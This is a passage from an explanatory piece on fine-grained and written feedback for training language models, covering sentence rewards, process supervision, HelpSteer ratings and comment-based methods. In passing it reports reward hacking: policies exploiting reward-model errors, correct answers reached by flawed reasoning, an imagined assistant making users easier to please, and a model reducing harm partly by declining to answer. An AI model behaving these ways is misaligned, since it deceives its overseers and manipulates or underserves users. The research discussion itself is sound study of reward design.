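Suppose the score starts at 0 and stands at 0.1, 0.1 and 0.6 after the first, second and third sentences. The rewards are then −0.1, 0 and −0.5, which clearly shows that the third sentence is the main problem. They add up to −0.6, while the single reward for the whole text would be 0.4. The two totals always differ by the same constant, so the training goal is the same and only the timing of the reward changes.

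Rewarding each sentence reduced toxicity much more than rewarding the whole text. The researchers generated four continuations of each prompt, took the highest toxicity score and averaged it over all prompts. This average was 0.192 before training, 0.130 with the whole-text reward and 0.081 with the sentence-level reward. With the sentence-level reward, toxicity also fell faster during training and the text stayed more fluent. This is good evidence that easier credit assignment helps, although Perspective was used both to provide the reward and to measure the results, and the continuations had at most 48 tokens.

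The other task was to answer questions using Wikipedia passages. The model, T5-large, first learned to imitate 1,000 human-written answers. Fifteen annotators, chosen from about 70 applicants, then marked the faults in its answers to other questions, using the three categories described earlier: relevance (which also covers repetition and incoherence), factuality and completeness.

Wu and colleagues trained a reward model for each of these categories. The relevance model outputs +1 for a part of a sentence without errors and −1 for a faulty one, and the factuality model does the same for whole sentences. Missing information has no location in the answer, so the completeness model gives the whole answer a single score. They trained it on comparisons between pairs of answers, using the same Bradley–Terry loss as ordinary reward models.

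The reward for the token at position *t* combines all three:

$$r_t = \sum_{k=1}^{3} \sum_{j=1}^{L_k} \mathbb{1}(t = T_j^k)\, w_k\, R_k(x, y, j) \;-\; \beta \log \frac{\pi(a_t \mid s_t)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a_t \mid s_t)}$$

*k* numbers the categories, *L*<sub>*k*</sub> is the number of segments that category *k* divides the answer into, and *R*<sub>*k*</sub> is the reward for segment *j*. 𝟙 equals 1 when the token is the segment's last, at position *T*<sub>*j*</sub><sup>*k*</sup>, and 0 otherwise, so each reward arrives as soon as its segment is complete. The weights *w*<sub>*k*</sub> were 0.3 for relevance, 0.5 for factuality and 0.3 for completeness. The last term is the usual KL penalty, applied to each token *a*<sub>*t*</sub> given the text before it, *s*<sub>*t*</sub>.

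We can apply this to the Moon answer, leaving out the KL penalty. The method splits sentences into parts at commas and semicolons, so the four sentences have one, two, three and one parts. We assume that the reward models make no mistakes and that the completeness score is 0.5.

| Sentence | Relevance | Factuality | Completeness | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. The Sun lights one half | +0.3 | +0.5 | | 0.80 |
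| 2. We see more or less of it | +0.6 | +0.5 | | 1.10 |
| 3. The cycle takes 14 days | +0.9 | −0.5 | | 0.40 |
| 4. Repeats sentence 2 | −0.3 | +0.5 | +0.15 | 0.35 |

The answer's total reward is 2.65. Changing 14 to 29.5 would add 1.0, all of it at the end of sentence 3. PPO uses a second network, the value model, to predict the reward still to come. When the prediction is wrong, PPO applies a share of the correction to each earlier token, and the share shrinks by a fixed factor with each token further back. Wu and colleagues set this factor to 0.95 for fine-grained rewards and 0.99 for whole-answer rewards. With no other discounting, a token thirty places back receives 21% of a correction in the fine-grained system and 74% in the whole-answer system. The whole-answer system therefore spreads the effect of a low reward over sound and faulty sentences alike.

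The example also shows that these weights can favour padding, even with perfect reward models. Sentence 4 is pure repetition, but it earns a net 0.2 before the completeness reward because it is true. The false sentence also earns a net positive reward, because its commas divide it into three relevant parts.

Wu and colleagues compared the resulting policy with one trained on preferences from the same annotators. On 200 test questions, annotators found fewer errors of every type in the fine-grained policy's answers. They judged its answers more complete 19.5% of the time and less complete 9.5% of the time. For overall quality, they preferred the fine-grained policy in 30.5% of cases and the preference-trained one in 24.5%, with 45% tied. This difference in overall preference could easily be due to chance.

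The preference-trained policy made fewer factual errors than the model it started from but produced more irrelevant and repetitive text. Its single score apparently hid this decline behind the improvement in accuracy.

Annotators took about six minutes per question either to compare four answers or to mark up one. Two annotators rarely highlighted exactly the same words, but they agreed 83% of the time on whether part of a sentence was irrelevant, repetitive or incoherent, 92% on whether a sentence had a factual error, and 85% on whether an answer was complete. These raw figures include agreement by chance. According to Wu and colleagues, annotators agreed less when they compared answers.

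The reward models showed a similar pattern. The one trained on overall preferences picked the preferred answer only 57.2% of the time, when guessing would achieve 50%. The completeness model judged 70.9% of pairs correctly, the relevance model 69.6% of sentence parts and the factuality model 77.8% of sentences. The factuality model's advantage over guessing is smaller than its score suggests, because 68% of the sentences in its training data had no factual error, so always answering "no error" would have scored about 68% on a similar mix.

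GPT-2 large and T5-large each have under a billion parameters and were already small by 2023 standards. The experiments show that the method works, but not how much it would improve a far more capable model.

### When the rewards conflict

Wu and colleagues removed one reward at a time and retrained the policy to find out what each reward contributed. They then scored the results with their reward models.

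| Rewards used | Parts judged relevant | Sentences judged factual | Completeness score | Length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All three | 51.6% | 82.5% | 0.27 | 100% |
| Without relevance | 24.9% | 77.1% | 0.74 | 176% |
| Without factuality | 71.6% | 64.0% | −0.18 | 77% |
| Without completeness | 56.5% | 79.9% | 0.12 | 92% |

Without the relevance reward, the policy copied long stretches of the passages. Without the factuality reward, it gave direct answers that ignored the passages and were often made up. Without the completeness reward, its answers were short and accurate but left out information.

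The rewards conflict even when all three are used, because background information makes an answer more complete and less direct. Doubling the weight on relevance from 0.2 to 0.4, with the others fixed, shortened the answers by about a third and raised the share of relevant parts from 42.5% to 63.7%. It also lowered the share of factual sentences from 86.0% to 76.0%. Wu and colleagues present the weights as a way to customise a model for different users, but someone still has to decide how many more false sentences to accept in exchange for a shorter answer, which can't be determined from the annotators' marks.

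### Feedback on each step of a solution

Process supervision applies the same idea to reasoning, where a model can reach the right answer in the wrong way. In a 2022 experiment, one model was asked how many face masks a man uses in two days if he goes out three times a day and changes his mask twice each time. It gave the right answer, 12, after explaining that there are "2 days in a day". A check of only the final answer would give this solution full reward.

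*Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* (Uesato, Kushman and colleagues, 2022) compared the two kinds of feedback on school mathematics problems from GSM8K. The researchers, at DeepMind, started with a 70-billion-parameter model. For outcome feedback, they had it generate solutions, kept those with the right final answer, trained it on them and repeated the cycle. For process feedback, they trained it to imitate step-by-step solutions written by people.

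They also trained two reward models to pick the best of 96 attempts at each problem. The outcome reward model learned from automatic checks of final answers. The process reward model learned from 9,856 step labels, which came from annotators marking the first major mistake in each of 1,560 solutions. Because they had so few step labels, they started the process reward model as a copy of the outcome reward model.

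| Training | Choice among attempts | Wrong final answer | Right answer, flawed reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Final answers only | Majority vote | 23.5% | 19.8% |
| Imitating human steps | Majority vote | 22.3% | 11.4% |
| Final answers only | Outcome reward model | 16.6% | 12.4% |
| Imitating human steps | Outcome reward model | 14.8% | 4.4% |
| Imitating human steps | Process reward model | 14.1% | 3.5% |

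The final column counts only solutions with the right answer. The two kinds of training produced similar numbers of wrong answers, although outcome feedback needed only the numerical answer to each problem and process feedback needed a full written solution. Flawed reasoning was much more common with outcome feedback alone. Uesato and colleagues conclude that outcome feedback is the more efficient choice when only the answer matters, but that process feedback, or something that imitates it, is necessary when the reasoning matters too.

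The outcome reward model could also approximate process feedback. Its predictions matched the annotators' step labels 85% of the time, compared with 77% for the final-answer labels it was trained on, probably because recognising a sound step is easier than calculating the answer. When the researchers used this model's scores to train the policy that had not been trained on human steps, flawed reasoning fell from 12.4% to 5.5%. They warn that this result may be specific to mathematics, where bad steps rarely lead to right answers.

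Six months later, Lightman and colleagues at OpenAI found a clear advantage for process supervision even on final answers. They used the much harder competition problems of the MATH dataset, solutions from a version of GPT-4, and the 800,000 step labels described earlier. They tested only how well each reward model could choose a correct solution from many attempts, without further training the model that wrote the solutions.

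Their process reward model estimates the probability that each step is correct and multiplies the estimates to score the solution. If the four steps of a solution get 0.98, 0.97, 0.10 and 0.95, the solution scores 0.09, so one low estimate is enough to give the whole solution a low score. The product also falls as solutions get longer, so twenty steps at 0.98 each score only 0.67.

This model selected correct solutions to 78.2% of 500 test problems. On more than 200 questions from recent science and mathematics exams, process supervision reached 72.9%, compared with 63.8% for outcome supervision and 61.3% for a majority vote. However, the two reward models were trained on different solutions. Lightman and colleagues had shown annotators mainly wrong solutions that the current reward model rated highly, which they estimate made the labels 2.6 times as efficient.

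For a fairer test, they trained smaller reward models on identical solutions, using the large process reward model in place of human annotators. Step labels beat outcome labels at every amount of data, even when the outcome labels came from the large reward model, which could detect right answers reached by bad reasoning. Both kinds of label give the same information about a correct solution, since every step is right. For an incorrect solution, step labels add only the location of the first mistake, so the gain must come from that information.

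Lightman and colleagues attribute the conflict with the earlier result mainly to the amount of data. Their curves show that a small set of step labels works about as well as a large set of outcome labels, which was the situation at DeepMind, but that step labels work better as their number grows. The difficulty of the problems probably matters too. Most attempts at a hard problem contain an error somewhere, so learning that another attempt failed is of little use without knowing where it went wrong.

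Both teams also argue that process supervision is safer. Uesato and colleagues imagine an assistant rewarded for how satisfied its users say they are, which could increase its reward by making users easier to please. If people instead judge each action on its own merits, the assistant isn't rewarded for such later effects. Uesato and colleagues add that a model's written steps may not match the computation that produced the answer, so approving the steps doesn't guarantee that the underlying process was sound.

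### Process supervision in 2025 and 2026

Expert labels for individual steps are expensive, so researchers have looked for substitutes. *A Survey of Process Reward Models* (2025) divides the datasets into human-labelled, automatically labelled and mixed. In the usual automated method, a model completes a partial solution many times, and the share of attempts that reach the right answer becomes the label. *Enhancing Mathematical Reasoning in LLMs by Stepwise Correction* (2024) names four projects that built datasets this way. If 60% of attempts succeed before a certain step and 20% succeed after it, the step is probably a mistake. But it may instead be a sound step that the model is bad at continuing from, which a human annotator could have recognised.

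Jia, Rakhlin and Xie (2025), in *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?*, provide theoretical support for deriving step rewards from outcomes. They prove that the change a step makes to the chance of success, here −40 percentage points, can serve as an optimal process reward. They also prove that learning from outcomes is statistically no harder than learning from steps, up to a factor that grows polynomially with the number of steps, as long as the data cover the relevant situations. They infer that any gap between the two in practice probably comes from the algorithms. But a polynomial factor can mean much more data for a long solution, so step labels may still be useful.

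It is also unclear what counts as a good step. *A Comprehensive Survey of Reward Models* (2025) lists the difficulty of defining process rewards among their main drawbacks, and notes that some researchers would reward progress towards the answer instead of correctness. The repeated sentence in the Moon answer, for example, is correct but makes no progress. *FindTheFlaws* (2025) treats it as an open question whether process supervision works in medicine, law or biology, where errors are less clear-cut than in mathematics. Even in mathematics, *Step-Wise Formal Verification for LLM-Based Mathematical Problem Solving* (2025) cites evidence that process reward models typically fail on problems harder than those in GSM8K and MATH, and do worse than models that write critiques.

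Research on process reward models has nevertheless spread beyond mathematics. *Rewarding the Scientific Process* (2026) applies them to data analysis and cites earlier versions for web browsing and software engineering. Tasks in these areas are long and can go wrong at many points before anyone can check a result.

In training for reasoning, step rewards now mostly supplement automatic checks of the final answer. *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026) describes this role and mentions a method for code that rewards good reasoning only if the finished program is correct. *Reward Granularity in RLVR* (2026) compares mixtures of step rewards and final-answer checks. With equal weights, a solution with three of four steps correct and a wrong answer earns 0.5 × 0.75 + 0.5 × 0 = 0.375, while a check of the answer alone would give it nothing. *VeriGate* (2026) advises against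 making step scores the main reward, because policies learn to exploit the reward model's errors.

### Scores for separate qualities

Marks on sentences and steps show where a fault is, while ratings of separate qualities show in which respects the whole answer is good or bad. The best-known examples of such ratings are two datasets from Nvidia. *HelpSteer* (Wang, Dong and colleagues, 2023) objects that ordinary preference data never specify what makes an answer helpful, so a reward model may learn to reward something that merely accompanies helpfulness, usually length.

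About 200 annotators rated 37,120 responses from 0 to 4 for overall helpfulness and for four other attributes:

- **Correctness:** the response includes all pertinent facts and no errors.
- **Coherence:** it is clear and consistent.
- **Complexity:** writing it would take expert knowledge and not just basic language skills.
- **Verbosity:** it goes into a lot of detail.

Wang and colleagues report that the four attributes together account for 73.0% of the variation in helpfulness, which they present as a comprehensive picture of what drives it. Correctness alone accounts for 72.7% (the square of its 0.8525 correlation with helpfulness), so the other three attributes add almost nothing. Correctness may be most of what makes an answer helpful, or annotators may have formed one overall impression of each answer and based both ratings on it.

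For the follow-up, *HelpSteer2*, Wang, Dong and colleagues (2024) collected 21,362 responses, two for each prompt, and had at least three people rate each one. At first, agreement on helpfulness was only 0.465 on a scale where 0 means chance and 1 means perfect agreement. Clearer guidelines, checks and the removal of about half the annotations raised it to 0.791, but agreement on coherence reached only 0.428. Annotators rated the two responses to a prompt one after the other because seeing both made their scores better calibrated, which gave the ratings some of the advantage of comparisons.

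The reward model has five outputs, one for each attribute, and learns by regression. Training reduces the squared difference between each output *r*<sub>*q*</sub> and the rating *s*<sub>*q*</sub> that people gave:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{q=1}^{5} \big(r_q(x,y) - s_q\big)^2\right]$$

Wang and colleagues see two advantages over the Bradley–Terry model. Their model scores verbosity separately, so it can learn to distinguish length from quality. The scores also have a fixed meaning across prompts, so a correctness score of 4 on one question is better than a 2 on another. If annotators use the scale consistently, these scores supply the zero point that comparisons lack.

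A 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 model trained on the dataset correctly ranked 88.8% of the pairs in RewardBench, a standard test. The same model scored 73.9% after training on Anthropic's much larger set of comparisons. But it scored only 66.1% with the original HelpSteer, which has the same five ratings, so the quality of the data must explain much of the difference. Isolating the effect of the format would require ratings and comparisons of the same responses. Nvidia's later *HelpSteer3-Preference* (2025) went back to collecting preferences, with annotators rating the strength of each one.

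Reinforcement learning still needs a single number, so Wang and colleagues combined three of the five outputs into a "goodness" score:

$$\text{goodness} = 0.65 \times \text{helpfulness} + 0.8 \times \text{correctness} + 0.45 \times \text{coherence}$$

Suppose someone corrects the 14 days in the Moon answer but leaves the repetition. Annotators might then give it 4 for helpfulness, 4 for correctness and 3 for coherence, for a combined score of 7.15. The one-sentence answer might get 3, 3 and 4, for a lower score of 6.15. Now suppose the answers will appear on a watch, so the developer subtracts 0.6 for each point of verbosity. If the longer answer has 2 points of verbosity and the shorter one has none, the longer answer drops to 5.95 and ranks below the shorter one, even though no annotator has changed a rating.

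Choosing the weights is therefore a value judgment, even when it looks like a technical decision. Wang and colleagues chose the weights that best separated preferred from rejected responses in RewardBench, a collection of overall verdicts. The importance they gave each quality therefore reflects the priorities of whoever made that collection.

Keeping the ratings separate at least makes these priorities visible and easy to change. Nvidia's SteerLM method trains the policy to write responses that match a requested set of scores, so a developer can choose the mix after training. Requesting a 2 for complexity and verbosity gave better answers than requesting a 4. *Steerable Pluralism* (2025) uses the HelpSteer2 attributes to define different sets of preferences and tests whether a model can adapt to each. A reward model trained on simple verdicts blends its annotators' priorities, and nobody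 can adjust them separately afterwards.

### Marks on liked and disliked passages

Recent work has returned to marking passages, but uses the marks to guide revisions instead of training separate reward models. In CH-Wang and colleagues' project, each repair of a disliked passage yields a pair of responses that differ in one respect. This avoids comparing two answers that are each better in some ways.

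Marking passages took little extra time. On average, annotators took 419 seconds to choose between two long responses and 455 seconds to choose and also mark up both, which is 9% longer. They evidently spent most of their time reading the question, the source document and the responses. They marked an average of 4.7 disliked passages per response, but only 0.5 liked ones.

CH-Wang and colleagues then trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on different kinds of pairs and had people compare the results. On the Elo scale used in chess, the model trained on step-by-step repairs scored 1634 and the one trained on ordinary preferences scored 1465. The 169-point gap means the first model would win about 73% of the time, though the estimate is uncertain because it rests on 40 prompts. A model trained on only the first and last versions of each response scored 1612, so most of the benefit came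 from the repaired text rather than the intermediate steps.

CH-Wang and colleagues say they haven't tried having a model repair its own responses without human marks. Without this control, it is hard to tell how much of the improvement is due to the annotators and how much to the rewriting.

Annotators agreed moderately on which response was better, but their agreement on the exact passages and reasons was negligible. CH-Wang and colleagues regard this variation as information about what different people care about. That is reasonable when the marks only guide a revision, since a revised response can address several people's complaints. The disagreement would be a bigger problem for a reward model like Wu and colleagues' factuality model, which treats every unmarked sentence as free of error.

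### Qualities without a category

All these schemes require someone to decide in advance what annotators should look for. If a child asked why the Moon has phases, the best criticism of an answer might be that a child couldn't follow it, but the labels "irrelevant", "false" and "incomplete" don't cover that. With a simple verdict, an annotator can reject an answer for any reason, including one that nobody thought of beforehand.

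The objection is strong because training can damage a quality that nobody scores. When Wu and colleagues removed the relevance reward, the share of relevant text fell by half, as completeness improved at the expense of relevance. Any unscored quality is protected only by the KL penalty and by whatever overlap it has with the scored ones.

No single list of qualities suits every task. Creativity, for example, is valuable when writing a story but not when sorting emails. Wang and colleagues describe their attributes as "not exhaustive", and Wu and colleagues acknowledge that defining suitable categories for a new task takes considerable work.

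One partial remedy is to collect an overall rating alongside the specific ones, as the HelpSteer datasets do, so that a quality without its own rating can still affect the score. Another is to base the categories on annotators' explanations. CH-Wang and colleagues first asked three people to mark 100 responses and explain each mark in their own words. They grouped the explanations into 20 reasons for liking a passage and 19 for disliking one, and added an "Other" box to each list. They still expect tutoring, therapy or programming to need new lists. *Step-wise Rubric Rewards for LLM Reasoning* (2026) uses rubrics, or lists of explicit criteria, and assigns each criterion to the reasoning step it concerns.

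The free explanations and the "Other" box support part of the point, since both rely on written comments. When Wang and colleagues collected the critiques for HelpSteer3, they encouraged annotators to point out when a response was in a different language from the user's, a glaring fault that none of the five original attributes covered.

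## The case for feedback written in words

Annotators who write sentences instead of filling in a form can mention any fault they notice and suggest any remedy, including ones nobody foresaw. Suppose someone judges the four-sentence Moon answer on behalf of a ten-year-old and writes: "The cycle takes about 29.5 days, not 14. Children won't picture the lit half from this, so suggest trying it with a ball and a lamp." The annotator identifies two faults, explains the second and proposes a remedy for each.

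Supporters of written feedback argue that reducing a comment to a number discards most of its value. *Language Models Can Learn from Verbal Feedback Without Scalar Rewards* (Luo, Liu and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of two responses, one correct but redundant and the other compact but full of typos. Both might receive a score of 0.8, although they need different corrections. Some comments, such as "I'm not sure, maybe try again?", have no obvious score. Scores from different tasks also combine badly. High scores are easier to get on simple arithmetic than on a hard programming task, so a model trained on both gets most of them from the arithmetic.

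Comments are also plentiful. Song, Chen and colleagues (2026) point out in *Expanding the Capabilities of Reinforcement Learning via Text Feedback* that users routinely criticise chatbots' answers and that programming tools produce error messages. They see comments as a middle ground between a verdict, which carries one bit of information, and a full worked solution, which takes a lot of work to write.

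A comment is hard to turn into a change in the model's weights. Training makes a particular text more or less probable. A verdict identifies the text and the direction, but a comment identifies neither. Training the model to produce the comment itself would teach it to answer a question about the Moon with a correction such as "The cycle takes about 29.5 days, not 14." Researchers have mainly tried three solutions: having a model revise the response and then imitate the revision, putting the comment in front of the response so that the model learns which responses receive which comments, and adding comments to reinforcement learning.

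### Imitating a revised response

*Imitation learning from Language Feedback* (ILF) converts a comment into a text worth copying. Scheurer, Campos and colleagues (2023), in *Training Language Models with Language Feedback at Scale*, describe the procedure for summaries:

1. The model writes a response, and a person comments on it.
2. A model that sees the prompt, the response and the comment writes several revisions.
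3. A model picks the revision that best incorporates the comment.
4. The original model learns to write that revision from the prompt alone.

In the last step, the model's input includes neither the comment nor its first attempt, so the model doesn't need comments once training is over. For the Moon question, it would learn to give the right number of days and mention the ball and lamp straight away. Developers can then collect comments on the improved model's answers and repeat the procedure.

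The mathematical justification starts from the texts that a developer would ideally like the model to imitate. They would come from a distribution that strongly favours good responses:

$$p^*(y \mid x) \propto e^{\kappa R(x,y)}$$

Here *R* is the quality of a response, κ sets how strongly the distribution favours quality, and ∝ means "is proportional to". Nobody can draw texts from this distribution directly, because that would require scoring every possible text. Importance sampling instead draws texts from a distribution *q* that is easier to sample from and gives each one the weight *p*\*/*q*. This works well only if *q* produces mostly good texts, so Scheurer and colleagues use revisions based on human comments as *q*.

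They can't calculate how probable each revision was under *q*, so they assume that all the revisions were about equally probable. They also let κ grow without limit, which puts all the weight on the best revision *y*\*. The loss is then the one for ordinary imitation:

$$\mathcal{L} = -\,\mathbb{E}\big[\log \pi_\theta(y^* \mid x)\big]$$

In this account, comments help because they make good texts easier to find. The method also depends on a model that can follow a comment, which was difficult for models in 2023. When the researchers asked GPT-3 models to remove up to three specified offensive words from a sentence, the 175-billion-parameter version produced exactly the right sentence 38.5% of the time, compared with 8.2% for the 6.7-billion-parameter version.

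For the main experiment, annotators described the most important shortcoming of a model's summary for each of 5,000 Reddit posts. They also compared two other summaries and wrote an ideal one themselves. Chen, Scheurer and colleagues (2024), in *Learning from Natural Language Feedback*, report how often evaluators preferred each model's summaries to the ideal ones:

| Method | Preferred to the human-written summary |
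|---|---|
| Existing instruction-following GPT-3 | 22.5% |
| GPT-3 imitating that model's first summaries | 27.3% |
| GPT-3 imitating human-written summaries | 28.9% |
| GPT-3 imitating revisions (ILF) | 31.3% |
| ILF, then the best of 64 summaries | 50.8% |

These percentages are lower than those of Stiennon and colleagues because the model's summaries were compared with better ones. Evaluators preferred the new human-written summaries to the Reddit posters' own 72% of the time. ILF's lead over imitating human summaries is 2.4 points, and each figure has a standard error of 1.7, so the lead could be chance. Even a tie would be useful, because it would mean that comments can replace expert-written examples. That probably saves little work here, since summaries of at most 48 tokens don't take much longer to write than to criticise. Chen and colleagues leave open how well ILF works on longer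 texts.

In the last row, which uses simple verdicts as well as comments, a reward model trained on the annotators' comparisons chose the best of 64 summaries by the ILF model. This combination did best, though its result comes from a separate round of evaluation. Using the reward model to choose among 64 summaries by the existing GPT-3 model also beat every imitation method in the table, including ILF. In this experiment, comparisons therefore helped more than comments, but using them this way required generating 64 summaries for each post.

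The model was weak at choosing among revisions. Its pick beat a randomly chosen revision only 56% of the time, while the longest revision would have won 65% of the time.

### Learning from programs that always fail

The coding experiment makes a better case for comments, because the model could have learned very little from simple verdicts. Chen and colleagues used CodeGen-Mono, a 6.1-billion-parameter model, and MBPP, a collection of 974 Python tasks for beginners, each with tests that a correct program must pass. On 321 of the tasks, the model failed all 30 attempts. A pass-or-fail reward would have been the same for all of those attempts, so the model could not have learned from it which ones to repeat.

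Annotators chose one failed program for each of these tasks, explained what was wrong and how to fix it, and then repaired the program themselves. This took 27 minutes on average and cost $23 per program. The researchers discarded incorrect comments, repairs that failed the tests and repairs that changed too much of the original.

They used 44 of the tasks to teach a copy of the model to revise programs. Before this training, 2.0% of its revisions passed the tests with the right comment, and 0.4% passed with a comment on a different program. The content of the comment evidently mattered, even though the model used it badly. After training, 19% passed. The copy then produced at least one working revision for 61% of 128 further tasks, which gave 78 programs. They trained the original model to write these 78 programs from the task descriptions alone.

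| Training data | Programs that passed on the first try |
|---|---|
| Revisions based on human comments (ILF) | 36% |
| Human repairs | 33% |
| None | 26% |
| InstructGPT's revisions based on its own comments | 19% or 25% |
| MBPP's reference programs | 22% |

InstructGPT has two figures because it was tested with one example in its prompt and with two. The headline improvement from 22% to 36% compares ILF with training on the reference programs, which made the model worse than it was before training. ILF improved on the untrained model by ten points. Its three-point lead over human repairs is too small to mean much on 100 test tasks.

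Chen and colleagues suggest that the reference programs did badly because some were very unlike anything CodeGen-Mono would write. The revisions stayed close to the model's own programs and fixed the mistakes it tended to make, so it could learn from them by changing less. This advantage comes from revising the model's own work, which can also be done with marked passages, as in CH-Wang and colleagues' project. Comments supplied the information that made a successful revision possible, but the more bugs a comment addressed, the less often the revision worked.

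HelpSteer3 applies the same idea to general questions on a much larger scale. Its general and science prompts come from WildChat, a collection of about a million conversations with chatbots, and the responses come from models of varying size and ability. Annotators looked at two responses in turn and could review both before finishing their comments. Other people edited the responses, so each comment had to be clear enough for someone else to act on.

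Wang and colleagues use the data to train one model that writes comments and another that edits responses accordingly. Both run while the user waits for an answer, so human comments and edits can improve a chatbot's answers without changing the model that writes the first draft. The system gets better results when it generates more first responses, comments and edits, but each of these adds computation to every answer. ILF, by contrast, generates revisions only during training.

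### Asking for a response that earns praise

ILF discards the comment once the revision exists. The alternative is to keep the comment, put it before the prompt, and train the model to produce the response that the comment describes. To get a good answer after training, the developer puts a favourable comment before the prompt.

Abadal Lloret, Dhuliawala and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Aligning Language Models with Textual Feedback*, call their version of this method ALT. In the first round, the model answers prompts normally, and a reward model or model judge labels each answer with a short phrase *f*, such as "Excellent" or "Mediocre". Training then minimises

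$$\mathcal{L} = -\,\mathbb{E}\big[\log \pi_\theta(y \mid f, x)\big]$$

plus optional terms that keep the model close to its starting point and its answers varied. In later rounds, the developer asks for "Excellent" answers, labels what the model actually writes and trains again. Bad answers are useful here because they teach the model what "Horrible" means, and nobody will ask for that.

The first test was to make GPT-2 less toxic. ALT converted scores from Perspective, the toxicity program that Wu and colleagues also used, into five phrases from "very toxic" to "nontoxic". An earlier method, Quark, works in much the same way but uses five special tokens with no prior meaning. The average score for the most toxic of 25 continuations of each prompt was 0.527 before training, 0.148 with Quark and 0.082 with ALT. Both methods relied on the same kind of toxicity score, so ALT's better result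 suggests that training benefited from using words whose meanings GPT-2 had already learned.

Abadal Lloret and colleagues also report that ALT reduced toxicity by 62% compared with PPO. That figure is less reliable because PPO's score of 0.218 came from older work, and Perspective had changed since then. The same Quark model scored 0.196 in the older work and 0.148 with the newer version of Perspective.

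On Reddit summaries, GPT-4 preferred ALT's output as often as PPO's, and ALT's summaries were about a third shorter. ALT used 19,000 training prompts, compared with 116,000 for PPO, but ALT generated 96 summaries for each prompt, so it needed fewer prompts but not necessarily less computation. In a test on conversations, phrases such as "Harmless and very helpful" worked better than equivalent SteerLM-style numbers. With the numbers, the model became less harmful partly by declining to answer.

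These phrases are ratings expressed in words, with the fixed categories that free comments are supposed to avoid. When GPT-3.5 wrote free comments on the summaries instead, the method failed. After six rounds, GPT-4 preferred the new summaries to the starting model's 51% of the time, which is a tie, and to PPO's only 33% of the time. The researchers suspect that GPT-3.5 was too inconsistent, since it sometimes contradicted itself about the same summary. They add that small models may struggle with longer comments.

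A year later, Luo and colleagues got free comments to work with a stronger commentator, GPT-5-nano, and a learner with 7 billion parameters. Their *feedback-conditional policy* is an application of Bayes' rule. Let *p*(*c* | *x*, *y*) be the probability that a reviewer makes comment *c* on response *y*. Among all the model's responses to a prompt, those that received this comment have the distribution

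$$P(y \mid x, c) = \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\; p(c \mid x, y)}{\sum_{y'} \pi_{\text{ref}}(y' \mid x)\; p(c \mid x, y')}$$

Suppose the original model writes Moon answers A and B half the time each. A reviewer calls B "accurate and concise" 80% of the time, but says this of A only 10% of the time, when they miss its error. Multiplying these probabilities gives weights of 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.40 for B and 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.05 for A. A policy that responds perfectly to "accurate and concise" would write B 0.40/0.45, or 89%, of the time. This is also the best policy for ordinary RLHF with a β of 1 if the reward is log *p*(*c* | *x*, *y*), so a favourable comment can replace a reward model.

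The model learns the distribution by imitation, from a collection of prompts, responses and comments. It can't use the formula directly because reviewers comment only on finished responses. The collection can include comments that mix praise and criticism, since Luo and colleagues expect a model trained on "correct but wordy" and "concise but wrong" to infer what "correct and concise" would mean. They compare this with image generators, which can draw a banana surfing on the ocean without having been trained on such a picture.

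In a second stage, the model responds to prompts preceded by favourable comments, and GPT-5-nano writes new comments on the responses. If the original comment was "correct and clear" but the response contains an arithmetic error, the response becomes a training example for a comment about arithmetic errors.

The baseline was GRPO (group relative policy optimisation), a reinforcement learning method that samples several responses to each prompt and rewards each according to how far its score exceeds the group's average. GPT-5-nano provided these scores too. On five sets of mathematics problems, the model averaged 27.0% before training, 28.8% after the first stage and 38.7% after the second, compared with 38.4% for GRPO. On more general reasoning, the new method scored 47.8% and the best baseline 47.5%. Training on free-form comments thus worked about as well as training on scores from the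 same source.

The model learned what the comments meant. On the MATH500 problems, the first-stage model got 68.5% right after a favourable comment and 17.1% after one that called the response incoherent and incomplete. When the comment mentioned superfluous code, 74.3% of the model's answers included code. Rough comments in the style of ordinary users led to scores only 2.5 points lower than professional-sounding reviews did, which is encouraging for developers who have mostly user comments.

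The method still used some scores and known answers. Scores from GPT-5-nano determined which comments counted as favourable, and the researchers used the correct answers to select one right and one wrong response to each problem for the first stage. They also had to remove comments about length because these eventually made training unstable. Requests for concise answers led the model to write shorter ones, the reviewer praised them for being concise, and the model learned to write even shorter ones.

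### Adding critiques to reinforcement learning

The methods so far train a model either to imitate a text or to learn which comment goes with it. Song and colleagues combine critiques with a reward for success. The model attempts a problem, a critic comments, and the model tries again with the critique in view. Both attempts can earn the reward. The goal is to improve the first attempt, which the model makes without a critique, because users want a good answer the first time.

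Ordinary reinforcement learning on both attempts mainly teaches the model to respond to critiques. On Knights and Knaves, a set of puzzles about people who either always lie or always tell the truth, a model trained this way solved 35.2% of the puzzles on the first attempt and 63.6% on the second. Song and colleagues propose two ways to transfer the benefit to the first attempt.

The first is *self-distillation*, in which the model learns from its own better-informed answers. Call the prompt *x* and the second attempt *y*<sub>1</sub>. Each update changes the weights in proportion to

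$$\big(R(x, y_1) - b\big)\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_1 \mid x)$$

The gradient ∇ is the direction that makes *y*<sub>1</sub> more probable as an answer to the prompt without the critique. *R* is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. The baseline *b* is an average reward, which is subtracted from *R* in reinforcement learning so that the model learns from whether an attempt was better or worse than usual.

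The choice of baseline is crucial. If it is the average reward of the second attempts, which is a natural choice, the model learns nothing from those attempts when all of them are correct. Suppose the model gets two of its eight first attempts at a puzzle right and then, with a critique of each, gets all eight right. The second attempts have an average reward of 1, so the update for each is 1 − 1 = 0.

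If each second attempt succeeds with probability *p*, all *N* of them get the same reward with probability *p*<sup>*N*</sup> + (1 − *p*)<sup>*N*</sup>. With eight attempts and a 95% success rate, this happens 66% of the time. The model doesn't learn when all the rewards are the same, so it learns less often as the critiques become more helpful.

Song and colleagues therefore subtract the average reward of the first attempts. That average is 0.25 in the example, so each correct second attempt gets 0.75 and a wrong one would get −0.25. These updates shrink to zero only when the model already succeeds on its first try, without a critique.

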